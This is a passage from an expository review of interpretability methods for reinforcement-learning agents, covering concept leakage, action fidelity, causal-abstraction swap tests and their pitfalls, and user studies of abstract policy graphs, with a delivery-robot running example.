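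Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested the labels directly in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* They compared the answers of three vision-language models with reference labels for three sets of images. Precision is the share of the concepts a model reports that are present in the image, and recall is the share of the concepts present in the image that the model reports.

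| Images | Best labeller | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Grounding DINO | 97% | 90% |
| Celebrity faces | LLaVA | 69% | 67% |
| Computer-drawn shapes | CLIP | 32% | 30% |

Debole and colleagues suggest that the drawn shapes looked too unlike the photographs the labellers had trained on. This matters for reinforcement learning because many agents train in simulators and games. The labellers were also small by current standards, and the researchers expected that larger ones might do better. The list of concepts was fixed, so the results measure only the labelling. A language model that also writes the list can include concepts that are irrelevant or that nobody could see in an image, and these can still influence decisions.

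In *LICORICE*, Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o to label concepts for agents in five environments and found it effective in some but not others. They also point out that an agent reaches new situations as it improves. A concept predictor trained only on an early version of the agent may not have been trained on the states that the finished agent visits. Their method therefore alternates between training the policy and collecting new labels. An auditor has a similar reason to ask which version of an agent produced the states used to check the labels.

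Debole and colleagues' most worrying result is that a system can work well with badly wrong concepts. On the drawn shapes, one model detected the target object with a score of 0.96 out of 1, although its concepts scored only 0.31 for accuracy. A model trained on the reference labels scored 0.99 on both. The first model must have used information in its concept outputs that their labels did not describe.

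### How a concept can carry extra information

This problem is called concept leakage. It usually arises because a concept predictor outputs a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no.

Suppose the delivery robot's policy receives only one concept, "person in the aisle". When the battery is low, the robot dims its headlights, and the darker image makes the predictor slightly less certain that the aisle is empty.

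| State | Score | Reading | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the aisle | 0.97 | yes | detour |
| Low battery, aisle empty | 0.08 | no | detour |
| Full battery, aisle empty | 0.02 | no | aisle |

The policy can learn to take the detour whenever the score is above 0.05. It then chooses the best action in all three states, and the predictor is right every time. But an auditor who sees only the readings can't explain why the robot sometimes takes a detour when nobody is there, because none of the concepts covers the battery. Correcting the concept could even do harm, because if an overseer sets the score to 0 to confirm that the aisle is empty, the robot drives down the aisle on a low battery.

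Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out two formal definitions:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y), \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j).$$

Here C is the true answer for a concept, Ĉ is the predictor's output, and Y is the whole model's prediction target, which for an agent would be the action. I is mutual information, which measures how much information one quantity gives about another. The left-hand condition is task leakage, where the output gives more information about the action than the true answer would. The right-hand condition is leakage between concepts, where the output for one concept gives too much information about another.

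Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed how easily leakage arises. They trained a network to recognise two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both was always no. A second network then had to predict from the two scores whether each digit was odd or even. The correct answers contain no information about this, so the second network should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

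The concept network was not trained to distinguish odd from even, but its scores still leaked information about the digit because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". For example, a 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the exact scores of two confident "no" answers can help identify the digit.

In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues had a model decide whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but gave it concepts for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they have the same sign; otherwise it depends on the third number. They measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. With the true yes-or-no answers for the two concepts, that chance is 0.875. When they trained the concepts and the final decision together, it was 0.999, because the two concept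 scores also carried information about the third number. One named concept then looked more important to the decision than it was.

The agents that Raman and colleagues trained on concept scores could leak information in the same way. Their concept predictors were trained before the policies, but that order didn't prevent leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment. *ConceptTree* leaves more room for leakage, because its training also rewards concept scores that help predict the robot's next skill. However, an auditor can check the thresholds in its decision tree. A test of whether "person in the aisle" scores above 0.5 probably matches the name, but a test at 0.05 splits the "no" cases into two groups, a distinction the name doesn't explain.

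### Stopping the leak, and the price

The obvious remedy, rounding every score to yes or no, makes the robot's two empty-aisle states look identical to the policy. As before, the aisle is worth 8 with a full battery and 3 with a low one, while the detour is worth 6. If the two states are equally common, the aisle averages 5.5, so the robot's best policy is to always take the detour, which loses 2 in value whenever the battery is full. Adding a battery concept would solve the problem, but someone first has to realise that it is missing.

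Rounding concepts to yes or no does not fully prevent leakage either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal a surprising amount about an image. Two other remedies were less effective. When they gave the model an extra, unnamed output to hold missing information, the named concepts still leaked and the extra output did not reliably pick up the missing concept. Making the outputs uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated quantities can still reveal a lot about each other.

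Some designs represent each concept by a list of numbers, which gives the model more room to be accurate. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these representations tend to increase leakage. In a small comparison with one training run per design, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found about twice as much task leakage in two such designs as in a standard model. A fourth design scored almost zero, but only because it predicted from the image instead of its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the auditor has checked that the model uses its concepts at all.

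Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should not try to remove all leakage, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. He compared two models that identify bird species, each with just 22 named concepts. One was designed to prevent leakage and was right 47.6% of the time. The other also had 500 unnamed numbers and was right 73.3% of the time. Both predicted the concepts about equally well. The leaky model also responded well to corrections, because its training penalised mistakes that remained after all the concepts had been set to their true values. He calls leakage benign if it supplies what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part that a correction changes.

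He also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model and the one without leakage had 4.3 of the five in common, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the model without leakage. He concludes that the two models use the named concepts in much the same way.

This is a good argument for building accurate models that people can correct, but an auditor often needs to rule out faults. Similar weights on the named concepts do not show what the 500 unnamed numbers contribute, and a fault could lie there. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make it easier for a model to learn shortcuts, though he regards this as a general weakness of deep networks.

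An auditor can get a rough idea of how much a policy depends on leakage by rounding its scores and running it again. Mahinpei and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for improving a list of concepts. If scores predict much better than yes-or-no answers, the list may lack something that matters. For an agent, a good place to look for the missing concept would be the states where rounding changes the action. The robot would change its action in one of the two empty-aisle states, which would lead the auditor to the missing concept, the battery.

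### Nearly perfect predictors can fail where it matters

Even without leakage, a concept's name is only as reliable as its predictor. Raman and colleagues proved in 2026 that high average accuracy gives no worst-case guarantee. If every predictor makes some errors, those errors can result in the same predicted concepts for the two states whose action values differ most.

The proof takes that pair of states and finds every concept whose answers differ between them. It then reverses those answers in one of the two states, which makes the pair look identical. Each predictor needs to be wrong in only one state.

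Suppose the robot has 10,000 possible states. The two that differ most in action value are one with a person in the aisle and one with an empty aisle and a full battery. The concepts "person in the aisle" and "clear to proceed" separate these states. If the predictors for both concepts are wrong only in the state with the person, each is 99.99% accurate. But the policy receives the same predictions in both states, so if it has learned to drive down an empty aisle, it drives at the person.

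Random errors are much less dangerous. If a predictor is right with probability δ in each state and its errors are independent, the probability that a concept still separates two states it should separate is

$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2.$$

The first term is the chance that both answers are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong. For a predictor that is 95% accurate, the total is 90.5%, so the concept fails to separate the pair 9.5% of the time. Two such concepts both fail about 0.9% of the time, and three all fail less than 0.1% of the time. Extra concepts therefore protect against random errors, but in the worst case no number of them is enough. The formula also slightly overstates success, because when both answers are wrong, the states remain separate but have each other's labels.

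Real errors probably fall somewhere between independent errors and errors chosen to do the most harm, because they often share a cause. A dark aisle could lead one predictor to miss the person and another to report that the way is clear, so the second concept would offer little protection. An average accuracy of 95% doesn't show whether this happens, so an auditor would have to test the predictors together on the pairs of states that differ most in action value.

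## Does the abstraction match what the agent computes?

Even if every label is accurate, the abstraction may still predict the wrong actions. The usual check is action fidelity, the share of the agent's actions that it predicts correctly:

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_t = a_t\right].$$

Here n is the number of steps, a is the agent's action and â is the predicted action. The bracket equals 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't.

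Liu and colleagues measured fidelity over about 2,000 steps in each of five environments: Mountain Car, blackjack, a taxi task and two grid worlds. They averaged the scores of ten graphs per method. CAPS scored at least as high as two older methods, one by Topin and Veloso and one by Zahavy and co-workers, in every environment except a grid world called Cliffworld, where Topin and Veloso's method scored higher. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent acts so predictably there that a method can store the action for each state without losing any fidelity. A fidelity score means little without the number of groups, because a complete list of states and actions would also score 100%, and the auditor wanted to avoid reading such a list.

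To interpret the score, readers also need to know the highest possible score and the score a trivial graph would get. The agents in that comparison chose their actions partly at random, which limits how high the score can go. If an agent accelerates left 40% of the time in some state, accelerates right 30% of the time and otherwise coasts, the best single prediction for that state is right only 40% of the time. If the delivery robot drives straight on in 95% of its steps, a trivial graph with one group and one action scores 95%.

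### What a high score can hide

If 1% of the robot's steps are dangerous, a graph that is wrong on every dangerous step and right on all the others scores 99%.

Even a perfect score leaves room for error. If the true mismatch rate is p and the steps are independent, the chance of seeing no mismatch in n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record still allows at 95% confidence:

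$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If the graph correctly predicts all 2,000 steps, the true mismatch rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. At that rate, a robot that makes one decision per second would depart from its graph about 130 times a day. The limit is much weaker for dangerous situations, which matter most, because they make up only about 20 of the 2,000 steps. Even if the graph predicts all 20 correctly, the mismatch rate in those situations could be as high as 14%.

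Steps from the same run are rarely independent, because one odd situation can affect many steps in a row. If the 2,000 steps come from ten runs of 200 and mismatches tend to fill whole runs, the auditor effectively has ten observations. Even if all ten runs are free of mismatches, up to 26% of future runs could still have them.

Errors also add up when an auditor uses the graph to predict a whole route. At 95% fidelity and with independent errors, the chance of predicting all 20 steps of a path is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Predicting 95% of such paths in full would require about 99.7% fidelity. But if all the errors fell in one path out of 20, a graph with 95% fidelity would predict the other 19 perfectly. An auditor should ask for the share of complete paths predicted as well as the share of steps.

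### Counting mistakes by their cost

One remedy is to give each step a weight, w, so that mistakes count for more where the choice of action matters more:

$$F_w = \frac{\sum_t w(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{a}_t = a_t\right]}{\sum_t w(s_t)}.$$

A natural way to weight each step when measuring fidelity is by the gap between the agent's highest and lowest action values, which CAPS uses to mark critical groups for some agents. Suppose the gap is 0.1 on each of 99 ordinary steps and 4 on one step with a person in the aisle. A graph that is wrong only on the step with the person has a plain fidelity of 99% but a weighted fidelity of 9.9/13.9, or 71%.

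These weights are only as accurate as the values used to compute them. If the network wrongly estimates that driving at the person has a value of 5 instead of 2, the gap shrinks from 4 to 1 and the weighted score rises to 91%, so the graph looks better because the agent misjudged the danger. Harms the designer left out of the reward get no weight. An auditor can avoid both problems by listing the hazards independently and reporting fidelity separately for each.

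Another way to measure how much an abstraction's mistakes matter is to let it act in the agent's place. Bekkemoen and Langseth assigned each group of states the action that the policy most favoured there, then used those actions instead of the policy's for 100 episodes. The table compares the average rewards (higher is better) for their attention-based groups and for groups formed from the network's internal activations.

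| Environment | Original policy | Attention-based groups | Activation-based groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −114 | −133 | −114 |
| Cart Pole | 500 | 500 | 201 |
| Acrobot | −73 | −96 | −89 |
| Flappy Bird | 480 | 458 | 2 |
| Swimmer | 306 | 338 | 310 |

Plain fidelity can be high even when a graph plays badly. In Flappy Bird, the bird seldom flaps, so a graph that always predicts "do nothing" would match most of the agent's actions but soon crash the bird. Bekkemoen and Langseth also tried five other ways of forming groups, and all six alternatives to their method scored exactly 2.10. Each alternative probably gave every group the same action.

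Two policies can get the same reward and still behave differently. In Swimmer, using the attention-based groups to choose actions produced more reward than the policy they were meant to describe, so the actions must have differed in some states.

### Decisions that turned out not to matter

Researchers can also measure a decision's importance by removing it and checking whether the reward falls. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for finite-state machines extracted from agents with memory. They searched the large, unmerged machines for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on what the agent observes.

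The machines had surprisingly few decision points. The larger of two machines for the game Bowling had only five among its 630 states. The other states formed fixed sequences, each of which a diagram can show as a single arrow.

The researchers then tested whether the remaining decisions mattered. They took the branches at each decision point, starting with the least used, and removed them one at a time. Whenever the machine would have taken a removed branch, they forced it to take the most common one instead. If the score stayed within a set tolerance, they made the removal permanent. The researchers had extracted two machines for each task. These are the counts, in five of the ten tasks, for the machine with the more detailed code for observations:

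| Task | States at first | Decision points at first | After removing branches | In the smallest equivalent machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 1,097 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Bowling | 630 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Space Invaders | 1,914 | 35 | 0 | 11 |
| CartPole | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,389 | 249 | 230 | 19 |

In all seven Atari games, every decision point could be removed without lowering the score. A fixed list of moves, played without looking at the screen, did as well as the full machine. Before this removal, the Pong machine chose between three loops at the start of each round. The frames that led to different choices were almost identical, and the difference came from a tiny shift in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

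The last column shows that small diagrams can mislead. The original Boxing machine has no decision points, but the smallest equivalent machine has 14 states, all of them decision points. Merging combines moments from different parts of the sequence, so the small machine has to use the observation to distinguish them. Someone reading its diagram would conclude that the agent reacts to its opponent at every turn.

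Observations did matter in the control tasks, which start from varied positions. The CartPole machine kept two decision points, and at one of them it switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. In Lunar Lander, almost no branches could be removed without lowering the score too far.

The Atari result supports only a narrow conclusion. These versions of the games contain no randomness, so a memorised sequence can win, and the recordings do not show how the network would react to an unexpected screen. Other Pong agents failed when researchers hid the opponent, so some networks clearly do react to what is on the screen. Danesh and colleagues compare the unnecessary branches to a driver who chooses between two equally good roads according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature causes the choice but does not affect the quality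 of the journey. An importance weight would therefore give that decision almost no influence, but an auditor who wants to know why the driver turned left needs to know about the temperature.

### Situations missing from the recording

When Danesh and colleagues tried Atari games with randomness, the machines became hard to analyse, and most states appeared in only one episode. The researchers suggest that how they simplified the network's memory may have been inadequate, or that the network may really store many separate patterns and follow whichever is closest. Either way, a new episode would probably include states missing from the machine.

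A fidelity score can hide this problem if researchers exclude steps for which the abstraction makes no prediction. Suppose the abstraction makes no prediction for 100 of 2,000 test steps and correctly predicts 1,881 of the other 1,900. Its fidelity is 99% on the steps it covers but 94% overall.

An auditor can use the recording to estimate roughly how much it leaves out. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type as the share of observations whose type has appeared exactly once. If 60 of 2,000 recorded steps each show a combination of concepts that appears in no other step, the chance that the next step brings an unseen combination is about 3%. The method assumes that future steps come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so it doesn't account for a new warehouse, a broken sensor or a lamp that someone has moved.

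Recording more under the same conditions doesn't help with those cases either. The auditor has to create them, and doing so also begins to show what causes the agent's actions.

### Changing the input

If an abstraction correctly identifies what the agent responds to, it should predict how the agent acts when the input changes. For example, an auditor might remove the person from the robot's camera image and leave everything else unchanged. If the robot took the detour because of the person, as the abstraction indicates, it should now take the aisle.

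Bekkemoen and Langseth tested their attention weights by partly replacing the features that had low weights and running the policy on the altered input. The policy's reward barely changed in any of the five tasks. In Flappy Bird it averaged 492, compared with 480 on the original input. When they instead used weights from three standard methods for measuring a feature's importance, the Flappy Bird average fell to between 2 and 13.

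They point out that their own method had an advantage, since its training rewards weights that leave the policy's choices unchanged. The test was also too easy in some tasks. All four methods kept a perfect score of 500 in Cart Pole, so that result does not distinguish good weights from mediocre ones. And because the test measures reward, it could miss changes in individual actions that do not lower the reward.

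Changing the agent's inputs shows what it reacts to, but not how its network combines that information to choose an action. To find that out, researchers change the network's internal activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next.

### Swapping activations

*Causal abstraction* is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the workings of a complicated system. The algorithm has to match the system's output in ordinary use and also after corresponding changes to their internal parts. In the most common test, researchers run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and copy some activations from the source run into the base run. They make the same replacement in the algorithm and compare the results:

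$$N\big(x_b;\; h \leftarrow h(x_s)\big) = A\big(x_b;\; v \leftarrow v(x_s)\big).$$

N and A are the outputs of the network and the algorithm, x_b is the base input, and x_s is the source input. The chosen activations, h, are supposed to correspond to the algorithm's variable v. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. It resembles action fidelity, but it measures agreement after changes that do not occur in ordinary use.

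*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The task is to answer "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

The network receives four numbers, each 0 or 1. Two units in its first layer hold the difference within the first pair, and two more hold the difference within the second. If d and e are the sizes of those differences, the network's output is

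$$y = \max\big(0,\; |d-e| - 0.99\,(d+e)\big),$$

where zero means "yes" and anything above zero means "no".

1. The base input is (1, 0, 1, 0). Both pairs differ, so d and e are 1 and y is 0. The network answers "yes".
2. The source input is (1, 1, 0, 1). Its first pair matches, so the two units for that pair hold 0.
3. Copying those two units into the base run changes d to 0 and leaves e at 1. Now y is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, and the network answers "no".
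4. In the algorithm, the same replacement changes the first check from "different" to "same". The second check is still "different", so the algorithm also answers "no".

To confirm the algorithm, a researcher would repeat this for every pair of inputs and for both checks.

Another circuit in the same paper shows why the swap is useful. The circuit gives the right answer for all 16 inputs, and one of its parts correctly records whether the first pair matches. But a different part computes the output directly from the four inputs, so changing the record of the first pair has no effect. A person reading the circuit would find the first part accurately labeled, and no amount of ordinary testing would reveal that the output doesn't depend on it.

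Trained networks are rarely as tidy as the small one above, because they tend to spread each piece of information over many units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the same task, researchers could not find separate sets of units for the two checks. They could separate the checks once they allowed a rotation, which describes the same activations along new axes that each mix many units. The researchers then swapped values along these axes instead of swapping units.

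A learning algorithm usually searches for the rotation that makes the most swaps match the proposed algorithm's predictions. A flexible enough search might therefore always succeed.

### Can any algorithm be made to fit?

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this suspicion is largely correct. If researchers may redescribe the activations in any reversible way, however complicated, they can match almost any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The proof makes five assumptions:

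- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Some setting of each layer can produce any given output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, for the steps of the algorithm.
- The network already gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If a layer retains all the information about the input, a powerful enough mapping can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variable and produce activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The swaps then give the predicted results because the mapping computes the variable, whether or not the agent does.

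The experiments went further than the proof by including networks that could not solve the task. In one test, a language model has to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Ben found a mango, and Ben gave it to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues applied flexible mappings to untrained models, which had random weights and had learned nothing about names or sentences. On new sentences, 100% of the swaps still had the result the algorithm predicted.

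One reply is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations. In a model with 410 million parameters, these came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress at the task, as it should in a good test. But Sutter and colleagues could not give a formal reason for preferring simple mappings, and there is growing evidence that networks store some information in more complicated ways. The simple mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may have learned part of the task too.

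Another reply is that a mapping should work beyond the data used to find it. The proof shows only that a suitable mapping exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting. In their tests, the learned mappings had low accuracy on sentences with names absent from the training data. Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that researchers should study these questions in connection with generalisation and prediction. They accept that whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which mappings one allows, and they tie that choice to the explanation's purpose.

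Both replies suggest practical checks for an auditor. If a mapping scores as well on an untrained copy of the network as on the trained one, or fails in new situations, it is no evidence about what the trained network computes.

### Simple mappings can mislead too

Restricting the mapping only partly solves the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear mappings can join two unrelated parts of a network and make one appear to control the other.

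Suppose the delivery robot's network contains two numbers, u and v. u is 1 if the shelves are red and −1 if they are blue, and nothing later in the network uses it. The robot takes the detour if v is above zero. In two states with an empty aisle, one with blue shelves and one with red, v is −0.5, so the robot drives down the aisle both times.

An auditor now describes the activations by the sum u + v and the difference u − v, which amounts to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The blue state has a sum of −1.5 and a difference of −0.5. The red state has a sum of 0.5. Copying that sum into the blue state, and keeping the difference, gives

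$$v = \frac{0.5 - (-0.5)}{2} = 0.5,$$

and the robot takes the detour. The swap makes it look as if red shelves cause detours, when the colour has no effect on the robot at all.

Ordinary behaviour would expose this mistake, since the robot takes the aisle whatever the colour. A false explanation is harder to detect when it also fits ordinary behaviour. Sutter and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, adds two-digit numbers. A plausible algorithm adds the ones, records whether to carry a 1 and then adds the tens. The sum 27 + 64 needs a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so if the model uses this algorithm, replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81.

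Rotations alone could not produce this result reliably, but a slightly more flexible linear mapping could. The two-dimensional part of the activations that this mapping used appeared to represent the carry, but the model apparently didn't need it to add. When the researchers removed it, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1%. The researchers caution, however, that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

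The researchers also moved the activations within that two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while moving along the other changed the answer by ten. By contrast, when they tested singular and plural verbs, a feature they considered genuine, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs.

Researchers disagree about how much such cases count against the method. In 2024, Makelov and co-workers described a similar illusion that relied on a part of the network with no effect on the output. Wu and co-workers replied that a genuine representation can overlap with such a part, so an explanation that involves one isn't necessarily false. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network a variable is represented.

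### Applying swaps to an agent

These experiments used small classifiers and language models, and applying their method to a policy graph takes some care. In many graphs, the only hypothesis about the agent's workings is that the state determines the group and the group determines the action. If the auditor copies a whole layer's activations from one state to another in a network without memory, the agent will take the source state's action. The graph also predicts that action whenever it is right about the source state, so the swap only repeats the fidelity test.

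A swap adds information when the abstraction has at least two parts that combine. Suppose the delivery robot's abstraction is "take the detour if there is a person in the aisle or the battery is low". The auditor starts from a state with an empty aisle and a low battery, where the robot takes the detour. The auditor then replaces only the battery activations with those from a state with a full charge. The robot should now take the aisle. If the auditor makes the same swap when there is a person in the aisle, the robot should still take the detour.

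The auditor should also remove those activations during ordinary runs. If the robot still responds correctly to a low battery, the swap may have steered it through a mechanism that plays no part in its normal decisions.

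## Do abstractions help people predict what an agent will do?

An abstraction can match an agent closely and still confuse its readers, so an auditor also needs evidence from experiments with people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | Example for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
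| Functionally grounded | nobody | software measures the graph's action fidelity |
| Human-grounded | people doing a simplified task | volunteers look at a picture of the robot and use the graph to predict its next move |
| Application-grounded | the intended users doing their real task | safety engineers use the graph to decide whether the robot may enter a warehouse |

The prediction experiments described below are human-grounded. Their participants were crowd workers, students and other volunteers, none of whom had to approve or reject a real agent. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) gives a practical reason for settling for this kind of evaluation, which is that the intended users are hard to find.

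### Looking up the answer

People are usually asked to predict the agent's next action, a task that *Explain To Decide* (2023) lists as a human-grounded test. In the procedure that Gyevnar and Towers (2025) describe in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, a person receives a state and an explanation of the policy, then picks the action they expect from a list. The score is the share of correct answers, so the test resembles action fidelity with a person making the predictions. It is easy to mark and suits any environment with a short list of actions.

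Testing whether people can predict an agent's action is useless when the explanation states the action. If the delivery robot displayed "taking the detour" on a screen, people could predict its next move without learning the reason for it. An abstract policy graph comes close to this because its arrows name the agent's actions. Once readers work out which group the current state belongs to, they can copy the answer from the arrow.

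People may also guess the action without an explanation. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) gives a strategy-game example in which an arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" adds little because those units can only attack. Gyevnar and Towers therefore recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation or, in some cases, only a plain description of the agent's next action. That description is a useful comparison for questions that go beyond the next action. If people with a graph do no better on them than people with only the description, the graph's groups of states have added nothing.

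One such question is what would have to change for the agent to act differently. A graph that groups the robot's two kinds of detour together doesn't help readers answer it. Knowing the agent's next action may not tell people its goal either. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), people given a description of the agent's best action identified its goal from four options only 28.7% of the time.

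### Mountain Car with and without a graph

Liu and colleagues tested CAPS graphs on 163 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They chose Mountain Car because the agent's behaviour can surprise a layperson, as when the car drives away from the flag to gain speed. They hand-picked three frames from one episode, showing the car on the left slope, on the right slope and at the bottom. Each worker saw one frame with a CAPS graph, a graph from one of two older methods, or no graph. Those with a graph had to say which group the frame belonged to and what the agent would probably do next.

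| Graph | Workers | Right group | Right action | Both right | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | – | 3% | – | 37 s |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% | 130 s |
| Zahavy and co-workers | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% | 115 s |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% | 114 s |

Workers with a CAPS graph were more accurate than every other group, by margins too large to attribute to chance. But the paper's abstract claims a larger gain than the table supports, with people interpreting the agent correctly 80% of the time with CAPS and 10% with the next best method. Those figures match the results of only the 20 slowest workers with each graph, of whom 16 and 2 got both answers right. Among all the workers, the figures are 70% and 16%, the fourfold gain that Liu and colleagues describe in their results. The full sample is the fairer comparison, because keeping only the slowest workers raises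 the score for CAPS and lowers the score for the next best method. Even in the full sample, with 46 workers, the true rate for CAPS could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%.

The 3% accuracy without a graph is also far below chance. The car has three possible actions, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and the 28% for Topin and Veloso's graph is no better than that. Only one of the 33 workers without a graph was right, which suggests that nearly all of them shared the same wrong expectation, probably that the car would accelerate towards the flag. The CAPS graph corrected that expectation in a task that the researchers had chosen for being counter-intuitive. A graph has much less room to improve predictions when an agent does what people expect.

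The 87% for CAPS also needs careful reading, because Liu and colleagues revealed the right group before they asked about the action. Counts derived from the table show that 32 of the 36 workers who had found the group themselves chose the right action, as did eight of the ten who had not. The 87% therefore mostly measures whether people can read an arrow once they know the group. An auditor would have to find the group unaided, which more than a fifth of the workers failed to do.

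Neither rival graph labelled its groups in words, although Zahavy and co-workers' graph had pictures. A worker with a CAPS graph could match the frame to a label such as "High up on the left slope". The labels also mentioned the car's speed, which a still image leaves out, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. So the experiment can't show whether CAPS forms better groups or just describes them better. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since most readers of Topin and Veloso's graph chose the wrong action even after they knew the right group. The size or layout of that graph may have confused them. Researchers could separate these effects by adding labels to the older graphs, removing them from the CAPS graph and comparing all the versions.

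The sample is also much better for learning about people than about states, because the 163 workers judged only three moments from one episode of one agent. None was chosen to show a fault. The workers were probably more careful than average, since they had good records on the website and could double their pay by answering both questions correctly.

### Confidence after "what if" questions

Liu and colleagues also studied the "what if" feature of CAPS, which shows what happens to the agent after it is forced to take a different action. They sent a link to 50 students at Wake Forest University, and the paper's tables record 51 responses for an agent in a grid world and 44 for Mountain Car. The students rated their confidence from 0 to 3, answered three questions about a CAPS graph, asked up to three "what if" questions of their own, and then rated their confidence again.

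| Task | Confidence rose | Confidence fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world | 15 students (29%) | 10 (20%) | 26 (51%) |
| Mountain Car | 21 students (48%) | 8 (18%) | 15 (34%) |

The abstract again gives a higher figure, with confidence rising for 68.2% of users. That would be 30 of the 44 Mountain Car students, nine more than the table shows. However, 31 students in the grid world and 16 in Mountain Car could not report higher confidence because they started at the highest level. In each task, three-quarters of those who started lower became more confident.

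The study had no control group, so it is hard to say what caused the change. Some of this pattern would have appeared even if the "what if" answers had taught the students nothing, because people who give an unusually low rating tend to give a higher one the next time, and people at the top of a scale can only stay there or drop. The researchers also changed the wording of the question, asking about the students' understanding of the environment at the start and about the agent's behaviour at the end.

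Confidence would be weak evidence even with a control group, because more confident people aren't necessarily more accurate. In the grid world, all nine students who started at confidence level 1 correctly said how many steps the agent would need, but only 55% of those who started at level 3 did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the confident students thought they already knew how the environment worked and didn't rely on the graph.

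The students' other answers don't show whether the extra feature improved their understanding. At least 94% of them correctly gave the agent's chance of failure and its next action at a marked point on the graph. But the graph showed both answers, and the students gave them before asking any "what if" questions, so their accuracy shows only that they could read the graph.

Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings of this kind measure users' opinions and can vary with a question's wording and with who answers it. They would still collect ratings alongside performance tests, to check whether people's beliefs about an explanation match its effect on their performance. Opinions are still prominent in recent work. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) reports that 75.5% of participants preferred summaries written by a language model to explanations that show the agent in action.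 Zhang and colleagues report that participants in an exploratory study found causal graphs useful for inspecting strategies in a game. Neither finding shows that people could predict the agent's behavior better.

### A separate graph for each robot

When several agents work together, a reader also has to understand how their actions combine. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) studied teams of robots that each follow their own policy and see only nearby squares. As a baseline, they adapted an earlier version of CAPS by drawing an abstract policy graph for each robot and placing the graphs side by side.

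Their own method starts from a Hasse diagram. Each node is a task, marked with the robots that completed it, and an arrow from one task to another means the first must come before the second. If no path connects two tasks, their order is uncertain. For nine robots with seven tasks, a diagram of one episode had 8 nodes, while the side-by-side graphs had 534. The graphs covered 100 episodes, however, so the comparison exaggerates how much smaller the diagram is.

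Twenty people answered six questions with each kind of summary, about which robots could do a task, which were most likely to do it, and whether one task always had to come before another. On average, they got 4.25 questions right with the new summary and 3.1 with the policy graphs, a statistically significant difference. Boggess and colleagues then told participants their scores and asked them to rate the summaries on seven qualities, including understanding and trustworthiness. Participants rated the new summary significantly higher only for completeness.

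A score of 3.1 may not be far above guessing, since some of the questions were yes-or-no questions. The study had no group without a summary, so whether the policy graphs helped, and by how much, is unknown.

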